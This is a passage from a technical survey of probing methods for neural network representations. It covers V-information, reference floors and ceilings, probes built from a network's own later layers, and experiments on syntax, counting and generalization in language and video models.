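A conditional gain also has no fixed scale. A gain of 0.3 could be nearly everything the input had left to offer or only a small part of it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposed placing each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best score that a declared, restricted part of the input allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The difference between them is the headroom, and the normalized score is

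(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

No probe can beat the true ceiling, because the hidden state is a function of the input.

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies into one estimate. The network saw each study's result and sampling variance, but had to infer how much the true effects varied between studies. The probes predicted the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on both kinds of variance. The floor was a prediction from the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling was a prediction from both the variances and the results.

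On studies noisier than those in training, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the drop in R² doesn't show that the hidden states failed. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it. The conditional gain alone would have been misleading here. With linear decoders throughout, it fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom shrank almost in proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the gain was 95% of the headroom both times.

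Garg's floor comes from a specified part of the input, whereas Hewitt and colleagues' baseline comes from another layer of the network. The ceiling is the more important addition because it separates information lost in the data from information lost in the hidden state. However, the main normalized score compares the hidden state alone with the floor, so, like subtraction, it penalizes a layer for discarding what the restricted input already supplied. Garg therefore also gives a conditional version, which joins the hidden state and the restricted input before probing. In this experiment, the two versions' scores differed by at most 0.02.

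The result also depends on the choice of V. The same hidden states recovered 78% of the headroom against the exact ceiling, but 95% when both the ceiling and the probe score came from linear decoders. The second figure is higher because a linear decoder could not extract everything from the input either.

Garg also computed floors for published probes of language models. Most read Meta's Llama-2 models from 2023. The others read Othello-GPT, a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello.

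| Property | Score | Floor | Published or rerun linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | R² | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in New York City | R² | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 |
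| Age of a role-played user | Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The baseline for places used only the spelling of their names, and the baseline for Othello used which player had placed each disc, ignoring flips. Spelling explains much of the worldwide result, though a large gap remains, and almost all of the New York City result. In Othello, the linear probe gives evidence that the network computes flips, but only when the labels are relative to the player whose turn it is.

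The text-based floors use the same input as the network, the spelling and wording, so in principle they have the same information available. They are limited by how much a simple decoder can learn from the probe's training examples. A stronger decoder could raise the floor, and one that simulated Othello's flips would reach 100%. The floor therefore depends on the choice of observer, as V-information does.

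### V as a hypothesis

Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a network represents a property. The structural probe, for instance, tests whether the network represents syntax trees in one particular geometry, and later researchers proposed others, such as hyperbolic space, as better descriptions. If a linear readout fails, that counts against a linear representation but doesn't rule out the others.

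The reasons for choosing V have to come from outside the theory, and Hewitt and colleagues "intentionally avoid claims as to the 'correct' functional family". Pimentel and colleagues had doubted that probing made sense, but Hewitt and colleagues concluded that mutual information was the wrong thing to estimate.

This position resolves part of the dispute over complexity, because a linear probe and a deep one test different hypotheses and can both give correct results. It leaves open what to conclude when only the deep probe succeeds, because V-information is the same whether the network uses a nonlinear encoding of the property or the probe computed the property itself. Choosing between probe families requires another criterion, and an obvious candidate is what the network itself can do with the hidden state.

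Conditional probing does not provide that reason, because its joint probe receives the word embedding as a separate input, while a transformer's later layers receive only the hidden state. If a layer has discarded part of a word's identity, the later layers can't recover it from the embedding as the probe can.

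## Taking the network's later layers as the observer

A network uses a hidden state only through its later layers, which turn it into the output with a particular architecture and particular trained weights. If these layers are the observer, the choice of V depends on the network rather than on a researcher's preference for simple or powerful probes.

Suppose a hidden state consists of two independent fair coin flips, a and b, each 0 or 1. The label Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they match. The state determines Y, so an observer with unlimited computation gets 1 bit of information about Y from the state.

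A linear readout gets 0 bits. Its score for "the bits differ" is w₁a + w₂b + c. For any weights, the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same sum as the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the average score is the same whether the bits differ or match. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so any spread around that average increases the loss. The best linear readout therefore gives each label a probability of one half, whatever the bits are.

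An observer that can first apply a layer of two ReLU units, with any weights it likes, gets the full bit. One unit computes ReLU(a + b), the other computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and the readout combines them:

ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1).

This is 0 when both bits are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. If training has already fixed the weights of such a layer, the answer depends on what those weights compute.

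### Why a probe should mirror part of the network

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that a probe should have the same architecture as the component being studied. In 2020, some of the same researchers had recommended the most accurate probe available, because they wanted to know how much information a hidden state contains. In the 2022 paper, they asked how much of that information a given component could extract. The predictive family V is then the set of functions that the component can represent.

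The principle helps explain why earlier advice on probes conflicted. If the component is the network's last step, a linear map followed by softmax, the probe should be linear, as Alain and Bengio argued for that layer. If the component is powerful enough to extract all the information, V-information equals mutual information and the most accurate probe is the right one. Pimentel and colleagues add that mirroring a component also controls for ease of extraction, because it limits the probe's capacity. But that limit may be very high, and the principle does not favour the simplest probe within it.

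In the two-bit example, a linear probe is appropriate if only a readout follows the state, and a ReLU probe is appropriate if a ReLU layer comes next. No single rule for all layers, such as always using a simple probe or always using a powerful one, can be right in both cases.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, reaches a similar requirement from the philosophy of mind. Yetman gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature. The state must carry mutual information about the feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets the exploitability condition for someone who can navigate by it, but not for someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk.

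A successful probe does not show that the later layers can exploit the information, because a probe more complex than the network might learn a function that those layers cannot. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, in which one person's success with the clues does not show that a less clever person could follow them. Yetman therefore recommends small probes, since an adult can presumably follow any clue that a child can. But a small probe can miss information that the network could use, as when a linear probe fails on the exclusive-or but the network still has a ReLU layer to come. Giving the probe the same architecture as the later layers avoids both errors, at least in principle.

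Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, reviewed how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation and found the same dependence on a reader. They separate four things people may mean by the term: a state carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, its format is usable, and the system actually uses it. Whether a format is usable always depends on assumptions about the decoder. For example, the object a person is looking at can be identified from the signals leaving the retina, but only after a great deal of further processing. The person's brain does this processing, so one could say that the retina represents the object for that person, but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power.

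Neuroscientists often use a linear decoder as a stand-in for the next brain area. Baker and colleagues point out that such a decoder may be too weak, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, or too strong, because it can weigh every neuron's activity even though connections between neurons are sparse. In an artificial network, the connections and operations after each layer are known exactly, so we don't have to guess what the later layers can compute.

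Training gives another reason to expect a hidden state to suit the layers that read it. In *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) describe a game in which Alice commits to a family of classifiers, V, and Bob supplies the representation she has to classify. They prove that Alice can reach the best achievable loss exactly when Bob's representation maximizes V-information about the labels for her family. Mutual information is a poor guide for Bob because one-to-one re-encoding doesn't change it. For example, (a, b) and (a, a XOR b) contain the same information, but a linear classifier can read a XOR b only from the second pair.

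When a network is trained as a whole, its earlier layers are in much the same position as Bob, and its later layers are in much the same position as Alice. The training signal reaches the earlier layers only by passing back through the later ones, so it favours hidden states that the later layers can use. Alain and Bengio's argument about the last layer is the special case in which only a linear readout remains. The general argument covers only information that helps with the network's training task, so it applies to parts of speech only to the extent that they help a language model predict words.

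An ordinary probe can also be weaker than the later layers, however many units it has. Suppose a transformer holds bit a at one token and bit b at the next. A probe that receives only one token's vector gets 0 bits about the exclusive-or, even with unlimited computation, because each bit alone is independent of the exclusive-or. The next layer's attention step can bring the two bits together, and its feedforward step can then apply the two ReLU units. In a decoder-only transformer, where tokens receive information only from earlier positions, this can happen only at the later of the two tokens. A good observer has to reproduce how information can move between tokens as well as the amount of computation.

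### The architecture family and the frozen family

*Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) treats any layer as a possible cut point, with an encoder before it and a decoder after it. An observer made of later layers needs two cut points, ℓ and m. It takes the hidden state h_ℓ, applies the network's layers after ℓ up to layer m, and passes the result to a readout. F denotes these layers with their trained weights, so h_m = F(h_ℓ). If m = ℓ, F is the identity.

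The frozen family consists of all functions

softmax(W F(h_ℓ) + b),

for any W and b. The layers keep their trained weights, and only the readout is free.

The architecture family consists of all functions

softmax(W G(h_ℓ) + b),

for any W and b, where G is any function that the layers from ℓ to m could compute with any weights. In both families, h_ℓ means the hidden states at all positions, because that is what a transformer's later layers receive. Write I_frozen(ℓ, m) and I_arch(ℓ, m) for the V-information that each family gives.

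Both families satisfy optional ignorance for the same reason that linear readouts do. Setting W to zero leaves only the bias b, whatever the layers before the readout compute. For the blank input, the observer can feed the layers any fixed vector, since the readout can discard the result. Because b can take any value, the V-entropy of both families is the ordinary entropy H(Y).

The trained weights are one possible setting of the weights, so the architecture family contains the frozen family. Since enlarging V cannot reduce V-information when the V-entropy stays the same,

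I_frozen(ℓ, m) ≤ I_arch(ℓ, m) ≤ I(h_ℓ; Y).

Even when the aim is to use the network's own components, a readout is needed to translate activations into labels if the network doesn't output those labels itself. For example, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, but not the probability that "blind" is a verb in the sentence it has just processed. A linear readout has the same form as the network's own last step and adds relatively little computation.

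The readout does add some computation. In the two-bit example, neither ReLU unit outputs the exclusive-or, so the readout has to subtract double one unit's output from the other's. A more powerful readout would bring back the original problem, because one with its own ReLU layer could compute the exclusive-or directly from the raw bits.

If the label is something the network outputs, such as the next token, no trained readout is needed. A family containing only the network's output function violates optional ignorance, but adding every constant prediction fixes this. The V-information is then the entropy of the label minus the network's log loss, or zero if that difference is negative.

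A trained readout measures something different from the network's own performance. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* emphasizes that V-information is how much the best loss achievable within a family improves, so two systems can both have 1 bit of it even if one always classifies correctly and the other is wrong half the time.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define a close relative of the frozen family. They study model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of a second through a small trained map, the stitcher. Their family contains the second network's fixed output component, or head, both alone and preceded by any allowed stitcher. They prove that a conditional V-information for this family equals the stitched network's best loss minus the head's loss on its own hidden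 states, or zero if that difference is negative. This measures how much information usable by that head the second network's hidden state adds to the first's.

In stitching, the trainable part comes before the frozen part, so a stitched network can only predict labels that the head already outputs. In the frozen family, the trainable part comes after the frozen part. This allows the family to handle any label, but it adds a last step that the network itself does not perform.

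Almudévar and Ortega see having to choose V explicitly as an advantage, because it lets researchers decide what "similar" should mean for their purposes. Basing V on the later layers removes much of that freedom, but researchers must still choose m and the form of the readout, and decide whether the weights stay frozen.

### What the frozen family measures

The frozen family's V-information at one layer equals that of a linear readout at the layer where the family ends:

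I_frozen(ℓ, m) = I_linear(h_m → Y).

This follows from the definitions. Every function in the frozen family applies F to h_ℓ and then a linear readout to the result. Since F(h_ℓ) is h_m, the function makes the same predictions as that readout applied to h_m. The best loss is therefore the same in both cases, and so is the entropy we subtract it from.

One practical benefit is that measuring I_frozen takes nothing more than an ordinary linear probe at layer m.

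The equation also gives every layer up to m the same score for a fixed m. If the frozen family ends at an image classifier's last hidden state, the raw pixels score as highly as that state, because the trained network turns the pixels into it. We can therefore use the frozen family to establish that a property becomes linearly readable at layer m, but with m fixed we cannot use it to find where the network computes that property.

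The table gives the V-information, in bits, about the exclusive-or when the state (a, b) passes through a two-unit ReLU layer and then the readout. Each row shows a different result of training.

| What the trained layer outputs | Frozen family at (a, b) | Architecture family at (a, b) | Unlimited observer of the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
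| ReLU(a + b − 1) and 0 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| ReLU(a) and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The frozen family's score can be 0 either because the information is in a form that a linear readout cannot use, as when a layer outputs a and b unchanged, or because the information is permanently lost, as when a layer outputs only a. A layer that outputs ReLU(a + b − 1) falls between these cases. Its output is 1 only when both bits are 1, and the label is then certainly 0. Otherwise the label is 1 two times in three. On average, the output leaves 0.69 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the label.

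The result also depends on m. In a longer network, for example, the first ReLU layer could pass on a and b unchanged, the second could output ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1), and the third could keep only ReLU(a + b). Starting from the original state, a frozen family gets 0 bits if it ends after the first layer, 1 bit if it ends after the second, and 0 bits if it ends after the third. The third layer outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the label is 1 only for the middle value, which a linear readout cannot separate from the other two.

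Researchers could avoid choosing a single m by letting the observer place its readout at any layer from ℓ onwards. The family is then the union of the frozen families for all those endpoints, and its V-information is the highest score of any linear readout at those layers. In the longer network, it is 1 bit up to the output of the second ReLU layer and 0 bits after the third.

Hewitt and colleagues measured the losses of linear readouts at layers 1, 4, 8 and 12 of RoBERTa, and their results show how much the choice of readout layer matters. For coarse parts of speech, a frozen family that ends at layer 12 would have a loss of 0.161 bits from all four starting layers. If the observer could place its readout at the starting layer or any later one of the four, the loss would be 0.117 bits from layer 1 or layer 4, 0.129 from layer 8 and 0.161 from layer 12. By this standard, layer 1 is no worse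 than layer 4, because the layers between them do the processing that a linear probe on layer 1 cannot. These figures assume that the observer starts with the hidden states of the whole sentence, even though the final readout receives only one word's vector.

### Why usable information cannot rise towards the output

V-information can increase from layer to layer when researchers use the same probe family throughout, because each layer may perform some of the computation the probe would otherwise have to do. The result changes if the observer at each layer can also perform the computation of the later layers.

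Let f be the network's next layer, so that h_{ℓ+1} = f(h_ℓ). Write V_ℓ for the observer's family at layer ℓ and V_{ℓ+1} for its family at the next layer. Suppose that for every function g in V_{ℓ+1}, the combined function "apply f, then g" is in V_ℓ. An observer of h_ℓ can then copy every prediction that an observer of h_{ℓ+1} can make, so its best loss is no higher. If the two families also have the same V-entropy, it follows that

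I_{V_ℓ}(h_ℓ → Y) ≥ I_{V_{ℓ+1}}(h_{ℓ+1} → Y).

This is the data-processing inequality for a limited observer, extended to a family that changes from layer to layer.

The architecture family meets the condition for any fixed m. At layer ℓ, it contains every function that the layers up to m could compute, followed by any linear readout. One way to choose the weights is to give the next layer its trained weights and leave the others free, which reproduces the whole family at layer ℓ + 1. For any ℓ below m, the two results together give

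I_linear(h_m → Y) = I_frozen(ℓ, m) ≤ I_arch(ℓ + 1, m) ≤ I_arch(ℓ, m) ≤ I(h_ℓ; Y).

The frozen family's score is therefore the same at every layer ℓ. The architecture family's score starts at or above that value, never rises as ℓ increases, and equals it at layer m, where both families are reduced to a linear readout.

Linear probes can still improve with depth, as Alain and Bengio found, because the family of linear readouts doesn't meet the condition. Unlike the architecture family, it doesn't shrink by one layer each time the network completes a layer.

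The architecture family's score can fall even when the network has lost no information in the ordinary sense. One example is the trained layer that passes a and b on unchanged. Before that layer, the architecture family gets 1 bit about the exclusive-or, because some choice of the layer's weights would let the readout compute it. After the layer, the state still contains both numbers, but the score is 0 because only a linear readout is left, and it can't compute the exclusive-or from a and b.

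The condition also fails if researchers copy a component of the same depth at every layer. A one-layer probe applied to h_{ℓ+1} benefits from the network layer that computes h_{ℓ+1} as well as its own, so an observer of h_ℓ would need two layers to reproduce its predictions. With such probes, including a single attention head trained afresh at each layer, usable information can rise as well as fall. The shape of the curve therefore depends on whether m stays fixed or moves with ℓ.

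Van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, proves a general version of the inequality in decision theory, where someone observes the outcome of an experiment and uses a decision rule to choose an action. Further processing of the outcome cannot improve the best achievable loss, provided that, for every rule available after processing, the combined rule of processing the outcome and then applying that rule was already available before. The proof does not use probabilities or expected values, so it covers many kinds of loss besides log loss.

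Some restrictions meet this condition automatically. For instance, a fairness rule may limit how decisions depend on a person's group. It constrains the overall map from the facts about a person to the decision, and this map is the same whether the processing counts as part of the experiment or part of the rule. The frozen family restricts the overall map in a similar way, because every prediction has to be a linear readout of h_m, wherever the observer starts.

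Van Rooyen leaves computational limits to future work. They need separate treatment because processing an input and then applying a rule takes more computation than applying the rule alone, so the combination may exceed a limit that the rule alone meets. The architecture family avoids this problem by allowing one more layer of computation at layer ℓ than at layer ℓ + 1, which is exactly what the combination requires.

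For the frozen family, the inequality is an equality. Williamson and Cranko (2024), in *Information Processing Equalities and the Information–Risk Bridge*, derive an equality of this type for new classes of information measures that are closed under Markov operators, which are processing steps that may include randomness.

### What the later layers could read and what they do read

The two families measure exploitability differently. The architecture family measures what layers of this design could read if their weights were right for the task, and the frozen family measures what the trained layers leave readable at m. Pimentel and colleagues draw this distinction by using "could extract" for the most a component can get from a hidden state, which they say is only an upper bound on what it actually extracts. In the table, the architecture family gets 1 bit even when the trained layer discards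 b.

A small probe's success supports the claim that the later layers could extract the information, but it does not show that the information is available to the network as trained. Yetman's argument for small probes, which infers "exploitable" from "decodable", suggests otherwise. Suppose the label is bit a, and the trained layer outputs only ReLU(b). A linear probe on the original state recovers a perfectly, and a ReLU layer with suitable weights could too, but the frozen family gets 0 bits of usable information about a.

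The more generous standard is better for some questions. Baker and colleagues describe a person who has memorized a phrase in a foreign language by its sound, without knowing what it means. The memory does not help the person reply until they learn more of the language, but it may help explain how they learn. A researcher who plans to train a network further has a similar reason to ask what its later layers could learn to read. For a claim about how an existing network produces its answers, the frozen family is more relevant, because the network's weights do not change while it runs.

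Even with the frozen family, finding a property does not show that the network uses it. The researcher supplies the readout, and the network's output may not depend on the direction in which the readout finds the property. If m is a middle layer, the layers after it may discard the property. Baker and colleagues place usable format and actual use at different levels for this reason, although they acknowledge that the boundary blurs when the decoder is the system's own downstream machinery.

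V-information for the architecture family is also much harder to measure, because it depends on the best weights for several nonlinear layers, and training may not find them. I_arch is an upper bound on what the later layers extract, but the measured score is only a lower bound on I_arch, apart from sampling error, so the score may be above or below what the network extracts.

Starting the probe's training from the network's own weights would reduce this problem. If the readout were well fitted, the probe would begin at the frozen family's score, and any improvement on fresh examples would be evidence of what further training of those layers could add. A probe that starts from random weights could end up below that score. In the two-bit example, it could fail to find the exclusive-or even when the trained layer already makes it readable.

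## Experiments that match the probe to the network's own reader

By splitting a probe's measured loss into four parts, Pimentel and colleagues show why a probe that copied a whole stack of later layers would be hard to interpret:

test loss = H(Y | h) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

Here ε₁ is the extra loss from the limits of V, ε₂ is the extra loss from imperfect training, and ε₃ is sampling error in the test set. Only ε₁ describes the component that the probe copies. They expect ε₁ to be small compared with ε₂ if V is as large as all of BERT, so in their 2022 experiments they copied a single attention head.

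### An attention head as a parser

An attention head determines how much each word draws on the other words in a sentence. It multiplies the words' vectors by two matrices, a key matrix K and a query matrix Q, and computes a score for each pair of words:

score(i, j) = (K hᵢ)ᵀ (Q hⱼ).

A softmax turns the scores for each word i into weights w_ij that add up to 1. Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that take in several tokens at once, so they are a natural place to look for its use of grammatical relations between words.

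The probe has the same formula and the same dimensions as the heads in the networks studied. K and Q start out random, and training adjusts them to predict the sentence's dependency tree. In this tree, every word has another word as its parent, except the main word, which attaches to a root. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights of its links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees:

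q(tree | h) = (product of w_ij over the tree's links) / (sum of these products over all trees).

"Dogs bark" has two possible trees, one with each word as the main word. If the products of their weights are 0.6 and 0.1, the first tree has a probability of 0.6/0.7, or 86%. A sentence of 15 words, the average length in the English data, has 15¹⁴ possible trees. Identifying one would take about 55 bits if all were equally likely. The matrix-tree theorem, a determinant formula, gives the sum of the products over all trees without listing them.

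To estimate the V-entropy, Pimentel and colleagues trained the same probe on vectors that depended only on each word's position in the sentence. This probe could learn, for instance, that a word's parent is usually nearby, but it had no access to the words. The position vectors were trainable, and a head may be unable to recover equally useful ones from the hidden states, so the setup does not strictly guarantee optional ignorance. Any resulting error would make the estimated V-information too low.

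They tested multilingual BERT on Basque, English, Tamil and Turkish, and two of its relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on English. They also trained a deeper parser to estimate the mutual information, which they assumed to be the same at every layer. The V-coefficient is the share of this total that the probe can extract:

C_V = I_V(h → Y) / I(h; Y).

For English, the estimated total was 31.2 bits per sentence. The table gives the results for the layer where the probe did best.

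| Network | Layer | V-information (bits) | V-coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |

The other languages showed a similar pattern, although the estimated total for Turkish was only about 15 bits, probably because its sentences were the shortest. The coefficients are less certain than they look, because both the numerator and the denominator come from trained parsers that may not have reached the lowest possible loss. The true share could be higher or lower.

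As a control, Pimentel and colleagues ran the probe on an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture, and it could not extract most of the tree. Mutual information would be the same for both networks if both are injective. Training had put grammatical relations into a form that an attention head could use.

Earlier structural probes used one matrix where an attention head has two, a key matrix and a query matrix, so the score from "dogs" to "bark" had to equal the score from "bark" to "dogs". With this restriction, the best result in English was 23 bits, 5 fewer than with separate matrices. Attention heads don't have this restriction, so the symmetric probe underestimated what they could extract.

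The probe matches one head closely but not exactly. It divides by a sum over all trees, which rules out any set of links that does not form a tree. No head does this, so the probe supplies some grammatical structure of its own. A transformer layer also has several heads and a feedforward block, which together could extract more than a single head can.

### What BERT's trained heads compute

The V-information is only an upper bound on what BERT's own heads extract. Pimentel and colleagues also tested those heads. They kept BERT's key and query matrices, put the resulting attention weights into the tree formula, and counted how many words received the correct parent. No head's weights closely resembled syntax trees, and every head did far worse than the trained probe.

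The 28 bits are therefore not evidence that any existing head extracts the tree. The test also doesn't show that BERT makes no use of grammar. One head might link verbs to their objects while another links nouns to their articles, and neither would produce a whole tree. Grammatical information could also affect where a head attends, even if the head doesn't attend to a word's grammatical parent.

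### Linear probes at the last layer

Matching the probe to the network's own reader is much easier at the end of a language model, where a linear probe has the same form as the output layer, apart from a normalization step. The remaining difference is that a researcher fits the probe's weights to one property, while the output layer's weights are fixed and must work for every kind of text.

Counting experiments show how much this difference can matter. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small language models how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated it ten times. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly.

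Venkatesh then fitted a linear regression at each layer to predict the count from the last token's hidden state. In Llama-3.2-1B, the regression's R² was above 0.99 from the first transformer layer onwards. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was still 0.93 at the final layer, just before the model gave the wrong answer.

A linear output layer could turn such a hidden state into the right answer. If a linear function of the state gives a value c close to the count, the output layer can give each possible answer n the score

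nc − n²/2,

which is highest for the whole number nearest to c. The trained output layer does not have these weights. When Venkatesh applied it directly to the state entering layer 14 of Llama-3.2-1B, the top number was 12 for every list length tested from 7 to 15. The regression and the output layer are both linear, but only the regression's output changed with the count.

Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to feedforward blocks at roughly 85% to 93% of the networks' depth. A probe can still decode the count after these blocks, so although Venkatesh describes them as overwriting the count, they seem to add a stronger signal for the wrong number without erasing the right one. Disabling the block in Llama-3.2-1B corrected none of its wrong answers. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the block's output with an average from other prompts brought the answers to within one of the true count for all six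 list lengths tested.

The evidence that these models represent a count is weaker than it appears from the R² values. Each probe had only 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15, and each repetition made the prompt one token longer. A probe that decoded the prompt's length instead would have done just as well. Prompts of equal length with different numbers of apples could separate the two explanations.

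Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, ran a much larger test with video models. They cut exercise videos into clips with 1 to 20 repetitions and generated synthetic clips in which one feature, such as a disc's size, changed periodically. For the two strongest general-purpose models, they used 1,000 clips to train a linear classifier that predicts one of 20 possible counts from the last hidden state before the answer. The table compares the average errors of the models' answers with those of the probes, measured in repetitions.

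| Clips | Model | Error of the model's answer | Error of the linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 3.91 | 2.49 |
| Exercise | Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.88 | 3.05 |
| Synthetic | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 7.75 | 0.62 |
| Synthetic | Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.77 | 0.59 |

Khoshnoodi and Bargal argue that the probe has no more capacity than the model's own output layer, so the failure must lie in how the model turns the hidden state into an answer. The probe and the output layer are not quite equivalent, because a number such as 17 can take more than one token, and this hidden state produces only the first. To allow for this, they compared the probabilities of the words "one" to "twenty", each of which is a single token. The most probable word was "fifteen" for Qwen3-VL and "eighteen" for Cosmos-Reason2, largely regardless of the count.

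The probes also had an advantage unrelated to the hidden state, because they could learn from their training labels that counts were spread evenly from 1 to 20. With that distribution, always answering "10" gives an average error of 5.0, which is lower than the error of Qwen3-VL's own answers. The probes' error was considerably lower than 5.0, so they must have used something in the hidden state, but part of their lead over the models came from learning the range of counts.

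It is less clear that they used a count of repetitions. Longer exercise clips tend to contain more repetitions, but Khoshnoodi and Bargal found that clip length alone predicted the count much less accurately than the Cosmos-Reason2 probe did. A probe after that model's first transformer block already had an error of 2.91, compared with 2.49 for the final probe, so most of what the final probe used was available very early in the network.

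The synthetic clips all lasted four seconds, which rules out clip length as a clue. Qwen3-VL received 16 frames per clip, too few to show each repetition separately when there were 20. Yet for clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, the probe was within one of the true count 93.5% of the time. Most likely, the sampled frames formed a different pattern for each count, and the probe learned to recognize the patterns. In that case, the hidden state contained enough information to identify the count, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model counted the repetitions and then failed to report the number.

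### Using the output layer on earlier hidden states

Researchers can also apply the output layer to hidden states from the middle of a network, as the logit lens does. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* uses this method to study how language models handle facts supplied in a prompt. It treats the output layer's log loss on the correct answer as each layer's conditional V-entropy. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, usable information measured this way rose through a range of layers and then levelled off or fell.

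The family here has one member, the model's own normalization and output layer, with nothing trained. At the final layer, this is what the network applies next, but at earlier layers it skips the layers in between. If the family also included those layers, frozen, every starting layer would get the same score. The fall in the later layers therefore shows that the hidden state had become less suited to producing the answer through the output layer, not that the network had lost access to the supplied fact.

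Ending the computation early gives more direct evidence of this. On questions about facts stated in the prompt, Llama2-7B scored 54.3 out of 100 when all its layers ran, and 70.8 when the output layer took its input from the best intermediate layer. Multiplying one layer's hidden state by five and running the remaining layers as usual raised the score to 75.0. The researchers chose that layer by testing accuracy on separate examples, so the improvement does not show that V-information is a good guide to which layer to change.

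They also proposed a way to choose the layer without labelled answers. Its derivation assumes that the V-information about an answer cannot exceed the V-information about the question and context that determine it. The same inequality holds for mutual information but can fail for V-information, because a limited observer may find the answer easier to predict than the text it came from. The researchers therefore rely on an observed correlation between their substitute measure and the V-information.

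### A probe made by deleting weights

Another approach keeps the network's weights at their trained values but lets the probe choose which ones to use. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) searched for a subset of BERT's weights that could perform a linguistic task with all the others set to zero. A small output layer turned the subnetwork's output into labels.

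The subnetwork probe was more accurate than an MLP probe when BERT was pretrained and less accurate when BERT's weights were random. A probe should show this pattern if it is good at finding what a network has learned but bad at learning the task by itself. The subnetworks were also more accurate than MLPs with one hidden layer at any given limit on complexity.

If researchers applied this search only to the layers after a hidden state, the resulting family would lie between the two families built from later layers:

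frozen family ⊆ subnetwork family ⊆ architecture family.

Keeping every weight gives the frozen family, and each way of deleting weights gives a member of the architecture family. Cao and colleagues searched for subnetworks in all of BERT, with text as the input, so their experiment measures what the network's weights can do with a sentence, not what its later layers can do with a particular hidden state.

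Even a search limited to the later layers can find a subnetwork that extracts information the intact network cannot. In the two-bit example, suppose the next unit computes ReLU(a + b) and the label is a. A sum of 0 or 2 reveals a, but a sum of 1 leaves it undetermined, so a readout of the intact unit gets half a bit. Deleting the weight on b leaves ReLU(a), which gives the full bit. Although the subnetwork uses a trained weight, it computes something the intact network never computes.

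### Representations suited to a particular classifier

Dubois and colleagues studied how well networks generalize to new data, taking V to be the family of classifiers that the network's own classifier belongs to. Maximizing V-information about the labels ensures that V contains a good classifier, but training may not find it, because other classifiers in V may fit the training examples equally well and do worse on new ones.

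Their decodable information bottleneck adds a second requirement, that no classifier in V should be able to distinguish examples with the same label. For instance, if someone divided photographs of cats into two arbitrary groups, no function in V should be able to predict a cat's group from its representation. The training objective combines both requirements. It minimizes

−I_V(h → Y) + β × (average V-information about arbitrary groupings within each class),

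where β sets the weight of the second requirement. In practice, several copies of the classifier try to learn arbitrary groupings while the rest of the network learns to make this impossible.

The second requirement prevents classifiers in V from fitting the training data but failing on new data. Suppose a classifier recognizes every cat in the training data but misses some new ones. Its predictions then differ between the training cats and some new cats, so a slightly adjusted version of it could partly predict which group a cat belongs to. If no function in V can make that prediction, V contains no such classifier. Dubois and colleagues prove that when a representation meets both requirements perfectly, every classifier in V that fits the training data best also has the lowest achievable loss on new data. The proof assumes that the input fully determines the label.

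They also tested the effect of training the representation with a different family from the final classifier's. The final classifier was an MLP with one hidden layer of 128 units. For each representation, they looked for a classifier that fit the training images but did badly on the test images. Its test loss was 1.41 when the representation had been trained for 128 units, 1.54 when it had been trained for 2 units, and 1.94 when it had been trained for 8,192. Without any regularization, the loss was 10.23. In theory, the largest family should have worked as well as the matching one, but it is harder to estimate and to train against.

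A further experiment applied the idea to 562 ordinary networks. Dubois and colleagues trained convolutional image classifiers with different depths, widths and training settings, and kept those that fit the training data almost perfectly. Each network ended in an MLP with two hidden layers of 128 units. They froze the layers before the MLP and trained new MLPs of the same design to predict arbitrary groupings within each class. They compared how well the new MLPs did this against the network's generalization gap, the difference between its performance on training and test images.

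The new measure's rank correlation with the gap in accuracy was 0.471, which means it ordered about 74% of pairs of networks correctly. The best of four existing measures, based on how sensitive a network is to changes in its weights, scored 0.385 on the same networks. But that existing measure had scored 0.484 in an earlier study with somewhat different networks, so the new measure's lead may not hold elsewhere.

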